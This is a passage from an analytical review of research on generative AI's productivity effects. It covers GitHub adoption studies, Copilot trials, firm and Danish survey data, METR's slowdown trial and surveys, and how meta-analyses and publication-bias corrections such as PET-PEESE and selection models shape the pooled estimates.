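| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The model fits the five autocomplete numbers well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit them. It predicts less than a third of the gain in files, commits and pull requests from interactive agents, whose data they did not use to fit the model. They take this as a sign that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

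In the model, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%. That figure depends on an elasticity of 0.25 at every stage and on developers not moving time from writing code to reviewing it, though someone with a review backlog probably would. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the parameters suggestive.

### Testing the method on tools without AI

If the method mistakes busy spells for productivity gains, it should also find gains from tools that have nothing to do with AI. Demirer and colleagues tested it on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription that had no AI features, and on Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any computer. A developer's first use of Docker shows up as a particular file in a project, much as first use of Claude Code does. Docker may well raise productivity, so they treat its effect as an upper limit on the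 bias.

| Outcome (standard error) | GitHub Pro | Docker | Autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +179% (81) | +183% (31) | +228% (18) |
| Commits | +14% (11) | +23% (4) | +36% (3) |
| Pull requests | −23% (15) | +22% (4) | +11% (3) |
| Releases | +8% (15) | +12% (5) | +10% (4) |

Interactive agents pass this test for most outcomes. Their gain in commits is 109%, which leaves 86 points after subtracting all of Docker's 23%. But their 20% gain in releases is only 8 points above Docker's, and the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

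Autocomplete does much worse in a comparison with Docker users, whose pull requests rose by twice as much as those of autocomplete users and whose releases rose by slightly more. This comparison is rough because the two samples come from different years. GitHub Pro subscribers are a closer test because they also joined in 2022 and were matched in the same way, but there were only about 1,200 of them. The 95% interval for the change in their commits runs from about −7% to +36%, which is too wide to show that the bias is small.

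### The same kind of tool, a different effect

The average for interactive agents also combines products with very different results. In weeks 21 to 30, commits rose by 199% for people who adopted Claude Code, 94% for OpenAI's Codex and 43% for GitHub's agent. Releases rose by 29% with Claude Code and hardly changed with the other two.

Demirer and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of products. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, so its users may be more skilled developers who would gain more from any agent. The signs of adoption also differ, since someone who writes an instruction file for Claude Code has probably decided to work with it regularly. In Microsoft's records, anyone who tried GitHub's agent once counts as an adopter.

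A tool's measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect fell and levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The effect of autocomplete did not rise similarly, and as far as Demirer and colleagues know, its model did not change during the period they studied. They conclude that better models explain more of the growth than users' practice does. A benchmark for "Claude Code" from the summer of 2025 would therefore have been out of date by the end of that year.

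### How well the results match the Copilot experiments

Demirer and colleagues compare their autocomplete result with the experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer, which they say tested "the same tool in the same time period". They find the results consistent and count this as external validation of their method. Two of the researchers, Demirer and Musolff, also worked on the experiments.

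The best-known figures from the two studies look similar, but the 36% is for commits and the 26% is for pull requests. Both studies measured both outcomes, so we can compare them like for like. The table adds the non-random estimate from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which, like the GitHub study, compares developers before and after they started using Copilot. The combined figures for commits cover only Microsoft and Accenture.

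| Effect of autocomplete (standard error) | GitHub study | Companies combined, experimental | Microsoft, experimental | Companies combined, non-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +35.9% (2.9) | +13.6% (10.0) | +18.3% (11.3) | +7.3% (2.3) |
| Pull requests | +11.0% (2.7) | +26.1% (10.3) | +27.4% (12.9) | +6.2% (1.7) |

For commits, the GitHub estimate is 22 points higher than the experimental one. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.9² + 10.0²) ≈ 10.4 points. The gap is 2.1 times that, so chance would produce one this large only about 3% of the time. For pull requests, the GitHub estimate is 15 points lower, a gap of 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Commits also rose more than pull requests on GitHub but less in the experiments.

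Part of the gap in commits comes from different ways of averaging. The experiments express the average extra output as a share of the average starting level, while the GitHub study averages individual percentages. In a version of the GitHub analysis that counts commits directly, autocomplete added 3.5 commits a week to a starting level of 17.8, or about 20%. That is much closer to the experiments' results, but still almost three times the 7.3% that a similar before-and-after comparison found at Microsoft and Accenture.

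The periods also overlap less than the claim implies. The GitHub data on autocomplete end in early February 2023. The Microsoft estimate gives most weight to the weeks around March 2023, and the other two experiments came later. As far as Demirer and colleagues know, Copilot's underlying model had its first update in February 2023 and its first significant update, to GPT-4, that November.

Both studies found that autocomplete raised output, probably by less than half. Their agreement is a weak check on the method, because the experimental interval for pull requests, 6% to 46%, would include almost any moderate effect. The estimates for commits, the GitHub study's main measure, match less closely.

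### The same stages inside 718 firms

Chen and Stratton followed software, including private code, through similar stages inside firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams, and cover about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared early adopters with firms that adopted late or never. They reasoned that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

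The two studies share three outcome measures: lines of code, commits and pull requests.

| Outcome | Autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues | AI assistants, Chen and Stratton | Interactive agents, Demirer and colleagues | AI agents, Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +12% | +741% | +30% |
| Commits | +36% | +9% | +109% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +5% | +65% | +23% |
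| Finished work | +10% (releases) | No clear change (resolved issues) | +20% (releases) | No clear change (resolved issues) |

Chen and Stratton say their estimates are consistent with earlier research, including the GitHub study, but at the lower end. They suggest this is because they measure adoption at the firm level, so their averages include employees who never use the tool. Their estimates therefore resemble the effect of offering people a tool, while the GitHub study estimates the effect on people who chose to use one.

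We can check that explanation with the figures in the table. If 35% of a firm's developers used agents and each gained 65% in pull requests, the firm's average would rise by 23%, as Chen and Stratton found. But the same calculation matches the result for commits only if 18% of developers used agents, and the result for lines of code only if 4% did, so a single rate of use cannot produce all three results.

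Differences in who took part and how the studies averaged them probably explain much of the rest. Professional developers in firms write code regularly, so they are more like the busier GitHub users. The second-busiest tenth of GitHub users gained 14% in lines, 25% in commits and 26% in pull requests, not far from the 30%, 20% and 23% in firms. The match may be partly luck, since the GitHub figures cover only AI users and the firm figures cover whole firms.

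The comparison groups differ too. Employees at a firm that has not yet bought an AI tool may use one on their own, which would make the effect of adoption look smaller. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their controls from the previous year, which risks attributing other changes between the two years to adoption.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed projects and resolved issues, which are tasks in a tracking system that close once the code is in use. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton compare this limit with the 30% gain in lines of code, but it is closer to the 20% gain in commits. They also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, to check whether AI had led firms to take on bigger issues, which would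 hide a real gain. They found no sign of this.

The studies agree more on the cause than on the size of the effect. Demirer and colleagues inferred a human bottleneck from how gains shrink between stages, without observing how long anyone spent on reviews. Chen and Stratton, who could observe the reviews, found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and received more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

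## Surveys and payroll records

Most office workers leave no record of their output comparable to a developer's commits and pull requests, so researchers studying AI's effects across many occupations usually have to survey workers. In Denmark, two economists could also compare workers' answers with their pay.

### Time saved and pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024, and about 25,000, at 7,000 workplaces, gave complete answers. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours.

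People who had used a chatbot at work reported how often they used it and roughly how many minutes it saved on a day of use. Someone who used one weekly and saved 15 to 60 minutes each time counts as saving 37.5 minutes of a 40-hour week, or 1.6%. Users saved an average of 3.0% of their working hours, with averages of 0.7% for teachers, 5.6% for software developers and 6.1% for marketing professionals.

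About 16% of users reported saving more than an hour on a day of use, and Humlum and Vestergaard counted all of them as saving 90 minutes. The largest saving this method can record for any user is therefore 19% of an eight-hour day.

The 3.0% is also an average for chatbot users only. About 40% of respondents had never used a chatbot at work, and if they saved no time, the average for all respondents is about 1.8%.

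To study pay, Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbot use. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the gap did not widen afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), came to the same conclusion with data covering a shorter period.

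| | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and hours data end in | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Time that users report saving | 2.8% of hours | 3.0% of hours |
| Estimated effect on pay and recorded hours | About zero | About zero |
| Average effects ruled out by the 95% interval | Larger than 1% | Larger than 2% |

The later version estimates 2023 and 2024 separately and uses a narrower comparison group, which probably makes each estimate less precise. Its wider interval does not mean that the effect grew.

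Productivity can rise with no measurable change in pay. In the 2025 version, workers' own estimates implied that only 3% to 7% of their time savings turned into higher pay. For a 3% time saving, that means a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, far too small for the payroll data to detect. Time savings also need not reduce recorded hours, since 85% of those who saved time said they spent it on other tasks. The payroll data do show that users did not receive the full 3% as extra pay.

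Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard found little sign of such a change. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

Surveys of firms give similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. According to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary, firms used generative AI widely but saw little effect on employment or on revenue productivity (roughly, sales per worker). Revenue productivity is also a different outcome from time saved. If employees save 2% of their time and spend it on other tasks, sales may not change, and managers might not notice if they did.

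The Danish data predate the coding agents of 2025, but US national figures still showed little effect in mid-2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the effects on jobs and productivity growth to be small so far. Productivity growth had picked up, but mostly before generative AI spread.

### How 3% and 40% can both be right

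Humlum and Vestergaard contrast their average with trials that often found gains above 15%. Much of the gap disappears once we account for how much of the working week people spend on the tasks studied in the trials.

Suppose a new employee in the invented office writes up five meetings a week. Each takes an hour unaided and 45 minutes with the tool, so the tool saves 25% of the time on this task. Over the week it saves 75 minutes, which is 3.1% of 40 hours. In general, if the tool affects only one kind of task,

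saving on all work = saving on the task × share of working time that the task takes without the tool

Here that is 25% × 12.5% = 3.1%. The table rearranges the formula to show how much of a 40-hour week each task would have to fill for the overall time saving to be 3%.

| Result | Time saved on the task | Share of the week needed | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot experiment | 55.8% | 5.4% | 2.2 |
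| ChatGPT writing experiment | 40% | 7.5% | 3.0 |
| Google experiment | 21% | 14% | 5.7 |
| Customer support (14% more output) | 12% | 24% | 9.8 |

Someone who spends three hours a week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, and saves as much time on it as their participants did, would report saving about 3% of their working hours.

The Danish answers suggest that savings on individual tasks were in this range. In the 2025 version, users spent about 2.2% of their hours using chatbots and saved 2.8%. If those tasks took no time beyond using the chatbot, they would have taken 5.0% of hours without it, so the saving on them was 56%. If checking and editing took another 2.2% of hours, the saving was 39%. This is a rough calculation from self-reports, but it shows that a small overall saving can come from large savings on a few tasks.

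Multiplying averages can mislead, however. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots used them on 37% of working days and saved an average of 7.0% of the day when they did. The product is 2.6%, but the actual average saving was 3.6%, because people who saved more per day of use also used chatbots more often. Anyone who multiplies an average saving by an average share of time, as economic forecasters often do, could make the same mistake.

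Humlum and Vestergaard offer two other explanations for the gap: trials have concentrated on occupations where chatbots help most, and participants often work under better conditions than ordinary employees. Users saved 3.6% of their hours where employers encouraged chatbots and 2.2% elsewhere, though the two groups of workplaces may differ in other ways.

They also call the Copilot experiment's 56% fall in time a "58% increase", which mixes up time and output.

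### The comparison that respondents have to imagine

By this arithmetic, the survey and the trials could both be right, but people may still report their savings inaccurately. Self-reported savings also depend on a comparison, because respondents have to imagine doing the same work without AI. One person may picture using a search engine, another may picture getting help from a colleague, and a third might not have done the work at all. Researchers see the reported saving but not the alternative the respondent had in mind.

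METR's slowdown trial offers a rare check on self-reports because it recorded both the developers' beliefs and their actual times. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, although their tasks had taken 19% longer. The gap between belief and measurement is about 40 log points, as large as the gap between the slowdown and the 26% gain at the three companies.

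These developers were in a better position to judge than most survey respondents, because they had just spent months doing similar tasks with and without AI and recording how long each one took. Someone who has used AI every day for a year has to remember further back to compare the two.

Even so, we cannot correct other surveys by subtracting 40 points. Subtracting them from the Danish result would imply that users lose more than a third of their working time to chatbots. The trial tested 16 people in one unusual setting, and the size of the error probably depends on the tool, the work and the question.

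METR notes that surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments in real workplaces. But most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

### Asking about speed and asking about value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. Their median answers were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers.

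The speed question asked how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI.

One of METR's examples shows why the answers differ. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. AI does not affect the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic completed them 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9 times as fast.

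Now suppose the website is only as useful as one ordinary eight-hour day of work. Without AI, the academic could have produced the same value in 36 + 8 = 44 hours, so the gain in value is 1.1-fold. Both answers accurately describe the same week. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers even when the quantity being measured is the same. People who say that without AI they would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have delivered half its value in one month. METR asked both questions and found a clear discrepancy between the answers.

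Some answers also seem too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the slowdown trial may have made them more realistic, or too pessimistic.

### Comparing the two surveys

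The surveys behind the Danish 3% and METR's twofold gain differ in almost every respect, not just their dates. Comparing the two figures could therefore mislead someone into thinking that AI had become dozens of times more useful in little over a year.

| | Danish survey | METR survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November to December 2024 | February to April 2026 |
| People | 25,000 workers in 11 occupations | 349 technical workers |
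| How researchers found them | Random sample from national registers | GitHub, academic directories, X and METR's own contacts |
| Response | 22% of those invited | About 2% of those emailed |
| Main tool | ChatGPT | Claude Code, which half of them use regularly |
| Question | Minutes saved on a day of use | Gain in speed and in value |
| Answer | 3.0% of users' hours | Threefold speed, 1.4-fold to twofold value |

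Better tools explain only part of the gap. METR also asked people to estimate what their gain in value had been in March 2025, a few months after the Danish survey, and the median answer was 1.3-fold. Producing 1.3 times as much in the same hours is equivalent to saving 23% of the time, about four times the saving Danish software developers reported. Differences in people, tools and questions probably explain much of the rest, though respondents may also misremember how useful AI was a year earlier.

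The low response rate matters because people with strong views about AI may be more likely to answer. To test for this bias, the Danish researchers randomly varied the prize offered for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes brought in more people, but the answers were not systematically different.

### What surveys measure that trials do not

A trial measures AI's effect on the tasks and people its designers choose. A survey can show how often people use AI, which parts of their job it helps with and what they do with the time it saves. Researchers need this information to estimate the effect on a whole job from the effect on one task.

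Surveys can also pick up effects on people who never use the tool. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had not used chatbots at work said AI had given them new work, mostly checking and responding to students' use of it. A trial that gave some teachers a chatbot would put people like these in the control group and treat them as unaffected.

In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor changes. The survey found no consistent link between how much they edited and how much time they said they saved, so light editing is a poor measure of time saved.

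Surveys are also cheap, and because nobody has to give up AI to take part, they can include the developers who stayed out of METR's late-2025 trial. AI companies can also survey their own staff, which matters to METR because it wants to know how much AI is speeding up AI research.

METR recommends that these companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. If people overstate their gains by the same proportion each time, the error cancels out in year-to-year comparisons, but nobody yet knows whether that proportion stays constant.

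METR also asked people how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep AI tools for that month. The median answer was 29%, but the question was hypothetical and the answers varied enormously. METR suggests a version in which some respondents would actually lose access to AI for a month.

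## Reviews that pool studies, and publication selection

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which may include trials, surveys and analyses of GitHub records, to give readers a single benchmark for the effect of AI. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, estimated an average gain of 17% across all kinds of work tasks. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, estimated an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations for programming. These averages are useful benchmarks only if the true effects in the pooled studies are fairly similar and the studies that reviewers can find are representative of those that researchers ran.

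### How a meta-analysis weights studies

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1 ÷ SE², where SE is the standard error. Cui and colleagues used this weighting to get 26% from the three Copilot experiments.

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each study has its own true effect. The standard deviation of those true effects is called τ (tau), and the weight becomes

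weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

Adding τ² to every study's variance makes the weights more equal. The table shows the results of both methods for the three Copilot experiments, using an invented τ of 20 percentage points.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on pull requests (standard error) | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) | |
| Weight if τ is 0 | 64% | 30% | 6% | +26% |
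| Weight if τ is 20 points | 50% | 37% | 13% | +27% |

The choice of averaging method hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when a few studies are far more precise than the rest. Coupé and Wu converted 1,161 estimates from 41 papers into percentage changes and averaged them in five ways.

| Method | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% |
| Fixed effect | 1.5% |
| Random effects | 18.9% |
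| Random effects, grouping estimates from the same study | 20.4% |
| The same, with related errors within a study | 16.7% |

In the fixed-effect average, an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 points counts 10,000 times as much as one with a standard error of 10, so a handful of very precise estimates near zero can pull the average close to zero. With a τ of 20 points, the more precise of the two would count only 1.25 times as much. Coupé and Wu reject the fixed-effect figure because the papers are too diverse to share one true effect. They prefer the last row, which fits the data best and gives their 17%.

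### Heterogeneity and the prediction interval

Heterogeneity is the variation in true effects between studies. Reviewers often report it as I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance. Coupé and Wu report an I² of 99.9%, and Maier and colleagues report 99%.

I² doesn't measure how much true effects differ. If true effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points but each study has a standard error of 0.2, I² is 99%. If true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points and each study has a standard error of 20, I² is 50%, although the differences are ten times as large.

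The prediction interval answers the more useful question of where the effect in a new, similar study is likely to lie. Roughly, it is

average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is now the standard error of the average. Maier and colleagues give a τ² of 0.22 and a standard error of 0.13, so the prediction interval runs from about −0.6 to +1.3. It would be slightly wider still if we allowed for the uncertainty in τ, which comes from only 16 results.

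The meta-analysis's 95% confidence interval, 0.09 to 0.58, measures uncertainty about the average effect. The paper describes it as the expected range of true effects, but that range is much wider. If true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of new studies would have a true effect below zero, even though the average is clearly positive. A company trial that finds a small slowdown therefore doesn't contradict the meta-analysis.

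A single study can't be used to estimate τ, the standard deviation of true effects across studies. To reanalyse the slowdown trial, the LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* therefore used values of τ from other fields, estimating an average of about 22 log points across medical meta-analyses and 31 across a small set of economic ones. If AI studies vary as much, the true effects of two randomly chosen studies would typically differ by 31 to 44 log points (√2 times τ). The gap of 40 log points between the slowdown and the 26% gain would then be ordinary.

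### What goes into the 17%

Coupé and Wu searched for studies from 2023 onwards that measured how using generative AI changed people's output at work. They found 45, of which 41 gave enough information to calculate a percentage change. Thirteen studies were about coding, and the others covered tasks such as customer support, tutoring and writing short stories. The paper is dated May 2025, two months before METR published the slowdown trial, so the 17% figure does not include that trial.

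The average combines time per task, items produced and graders' scores for quality or creativity. Coupé and Wu estimate 22.5% for measures of quantity and 8.0% for measures of quality, though this difference could be due to chance. The 22.5% is the closer benchmark for a study of speed, but it also mixes time savings with output gains, and the paper does not describe converting one into the other.

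The abstract also mentions some evidence that effects are stronger in experiments than in quasi-experiments, which use events such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in place of random assignment. This holds only on a second outcome scale, the Fisher Z score, which is based on the correlation between AI use and the outcome. In percentages, the average effect in experiments is about one point lower, and the difference is far from significant. Laboratory experiments hold constant much of what else affects the outcome, so they can show a stronger correlation for the same percentage gain.

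### Why a g of 0.33 is not a 33% gain

Maier and colleagues included 23 studies, but only 14 of them, with 16 effect sizes, measured productivity. The other results concern whether students learn programming better with AI. The average gain in learning was 0.14, which could be due to chance.

They used Hedges' g, which expresses a gain in standard deviations, whereas a percentage expresses it relative to the control group's average. Converting one into the other requires the ratio between the standard deviation and the average:

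percentage change = g × (standard deviation ÷ average)

A g of 0.33 is a gain of about 7% if people's results typically vary by 20% of the average, and 33% if they vary by 100% of the average. This variation differs from study to study, so no single percentage corresponds to the pooled 0.33.

This also affects comparisons within the meta-analysis. Maier and colleagues found an average g of 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, though the last two could be due to chance. They conclude that laboratory gains shrink in realistic work. That fits much of the other evidence, but the unit alone could produce most of the gap between laboratories and companies. If a tool raised output by exactly 25% in both, g could still differ widely. Results in a laboratory where everyone does the same task might vary by 40% of the average, which would give a g of 0.63.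 Weekly commits in a company might vary by 150% of the average, because many developers commit nothing in some weeks, and g would then be 0.17.

The type of setting accounts for about 36% of the variation in true effects between studies. The remaining variation implies a standard deviation of almost 0.4 between studies in the same type of setting.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one by one in order of publication. The average settled at about 0.33, and they suggest that better models may not be the main driver of productivity gains. But a cumulative average responds slowly to new studies. The mix of studies also changed. Several of the open-source studies with small effects came out in 2025, so a move to harder settings could hide the effect of better models. Merali's experiments, which varied only the model, found larger time savings with newer models.

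### Whether to pool at all

Wittig and colleagues considered a meta-analysis of AI coding assistants but judged it infeasible for now because study designs, tasks and measures differ too much. Even measures that sound similar can differ. For example, the time until a colleague approves a pull request is shorter than the time until the code is merged. Agreement scales are also ambiguous, because a developer who disagrees that "my productivity is improved" may mean that it stayed the same or that it fell.

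Reviewers also need to know why results differ, and many papers say little about it. Wittig and colleagues examined 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity and counted 44 different factors that the papers' researchers thought might have influenced their results. The typical paper discussed one, while the slowdown trial discussed 21.

Coupé and Wu give a practical reason for pooling studies: economic forecasters otherwise rely on very few, in one case only two. Maier and colleagues tried to limit the differences between the studies they pooled. They registered their plan in advance, excluded self-reported productivity and took one outcome from each study. They preferred commits as a measure and avoided lines of code where they could, because AI tends to write longer code.

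These rules make the studies more alike, but the studies still measure different outcomes. Nine of the 14 measured time per task, four measured commits and one measured lines of code. Slough and Tyson's argument implies that an average across designs like these need not equal the true effect in any of the studies.

Wittig and colleagues instead counted the direction of each result, which has its own drawbacks. They found that developers' opinions about AI were mostly positive, while objective and statistically tested results were more often neutral or negative. Part of this contrast may come from the coding, because they coded opinions by the most common answer and statistical results by whether they were significant. For example, a trial too small to detect a 15% gain would count as "no effect".

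A meta-analysis is more informative when it compares groups of similar studies than when it combines them all into one estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Either way, it can include only reported results.

### How selection inflates an average

Publication selection is the tendency for large or statistically significant results to be written up, published and cited more often than others. Researchers may not submit a disappointing result, and journals may reject it if they do.

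Suppose an AI tool raises output by 10% and many teams test it, each with a standard error of 10 points. A gain is significant only if it is above 19.6%, which is 1.96 standard errors. About one team in six gets such a result by luck, and those teams' estimates average about 25%. If only significant gains are published, the published studies will seem to agree on an effect about two and a half times the true one. The table shows how this depends on the size of the studies.

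| Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Share of studies that find one | Average of those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 4.9% | 98% | 10% |
| 5 points | 9.8% | 52% | 14% |
| 10 points | 19.6% | 17% | 25% |
| 20 points | 39.2% | 7% | 48% |

Selection does the most harm when studies are small, as many AI experiments are, and little harm when they are large, because almost all large studies find a significant effect. Partial selection also does harm. If one in ten of the insignificant results with a standard error of 10 points were published too, the published average would still be 19%.

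Selection can continue after publication, because many readers and journalists get their benchmarks from abstracts. In Coupé and Wu's sample, 20 papers gave a percentage gain in their abstract, and those figures average about 33%, roughly twice the pooled estimate. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of studies.

### Funnel plots and PET-PEESE

Reviewers often use a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision, to look for selection. Without selection, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones lie close to it, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel has fewer points. Coupé and Wu found more estimates on the high side of their plot.

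PET and PEESE are regressions that use this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. PET fits a straight line to the studies' estimates against their standard errors and takes the line's value at a standard error of zero. PEESE does the same with the square of the standard error.

We can test both on the averages in the table above, where the true effect is 10%. With the usual weights, PET gives 4.8% and PEESE gives 9.9%. PET overcorrects because nearly all large studies of a real effect have significant results, so the bias almost disappears as the standard error approaches zero and the line should flatten. If the true effect were zero, the average significant gain would be exactly proportional to the standard error, and PET would be the right choice. Reviewers therefore usually run PET first and switch to PEESE if PET finds an effect above zero.

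In Coupé and Wu's review, PET cuts the 16.7% estimate to 7.4%, which is still significantly above zero. They therefore moved on to PEESE, which gives 16.7% again, and concluded that publication bias is probably not a major factor. This is the usual procedure, but it makes the choice between 7.4% and 16.7% depend on that one significance test. PET fits their data better than PEESE by the measure they used to choose between weighting methods, though this measure is only a rough guide for comparing regressions with different terms. A cautious reader could take 7% to 17% as the range.

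An asymmetrical funnel can also have causes other than publication selection. In the invented office, the tool saves 15 minutes per summary for everyone. If the standard error is 5 minutes, the saving is 25% with a standard error of 8 points for new employees, and 50% with a standard error of 17 points for experienced ones. A low starting level raises both the percentage and its standard error, so the larger effects have the larger standard errors. Coupé and Wu calculated their percentages this way, so part of the slope that PET detected may come from starting levels.

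Small studies may also have larger true effects. Laboratory experiments tend to be smaller and less messy than workplace studies, and to use tasks that suit AI. Maier and colleagues found clear asymmetry in their funnel plot using Egger's test, which checks whether estimates rise with their standard errors. They then applied trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel and adds them. It added none, and they suggest the asymmetry reflects real differences between studies.

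That may be right, but trim-and-fill can miss selection when true effects vary a lot, as they do here. Study quality is another reason for caution. Maier and colleagues rated each study's risk of bias, and the average g was 0.08 for lower-risk results and 0.50 for higher-risk ones, though the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.089). They also excluded 29 reports that gave too few statistics, and none of the researchers they asked for missing data supplied what was needed.

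### Selection models, and a gap that researchers could explain

A selection model estimates how likely each kind of result is to be published, then corrects the average for the difference. In the example where all significant results and one in ten insignificant ones are published, counting each published insignificant result ten times lowers the average from 19% to the true 10%.

It is hard to find out that the chance is one in ten. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, propose two ways to estimate it. One uses systematic replications. Without selection, an original result should be larger than its replication about as often as it is smaller, so a surplus of larger originals shows how strong the selection was. The other uses the studies in a meta-analysis. If true effects are unrelated to study size, the results of small studies should look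 like those of large studies with noise added, and a shortage of insignificant results shows how many are missing. The assumption about study size is doubtful for AI, because the small studies are often laboratory studies.

Neither review of AI and productivity used a selection model. Coupé and Wu explain that the other available corrections could not handle several estimates from the same study. Research on nudges best illustrates how much selection can matter. Nudges are small changes, such as a reworded letter, that encourage people to do something without forcing or paying them.

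For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial, published or not, that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. They compared 126 of these trials with 26 published in academic journals. The sample sizes and detection thresholds in the table come from their 2020 working paper.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
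| Typical effect that a trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Average increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

The academic trials report an effect six times as large. Most of them would have needed luck to find a significant result if the true effect were 1.4 points. The working paper's selection model estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Correcting for this selection reduced the academic average to 3.2 points.

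Academics also used face-to-face contact more often, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. The effect of these design differences is hard to separate from selection. In the working paper, selection and low statistical power could explain the whole gap, but differences in the nudges and trials could alone explain two-thirds of it. The two estimates overlap because face-to-face nudges also had smaller samples. When the published version estimates the explanations together, selection, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70% of the gap, and the type of nudge accounts for most of the rest.

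DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the nudge units was an increase of 4 points, almost three times the true figure. People who worked on nudges professionally came much closer, at 1.95. Researchers who know mainly the published literature may also overestimate the effects of AI.

The comparison was possible only because the units kept a complete record. The reviews of AI and productivity had no such record, so missing results had to be inferred from the distribution of published ones. Accenture's abandoned Copilot experiment, which Cui and colleagues reported but left out of their 26% figure, is a rare published example of an unfavourable result.

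### Bayesian model averaging and research on learning

PET, PEESE and selection models can give quite different answers. With Bayesian model averaging, reviewers don't have to choose only one. They fit many models, with and without a true effect and with various forms of publication selection or none. They then weight each model by how well it predicts the data and average the results.

The largest use of this approach for AI concerns education. In May 2025, Wang and Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies, which reported that ChatGPT greatly improved students' performance. Six days later, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of an effect after adjusting for publication bias. The reanalysis received far less attention. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's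 paper in April 2026 because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. By then, hundreds of papers had cited it, according to *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an article on the website of NEPC, an American education policy centre.

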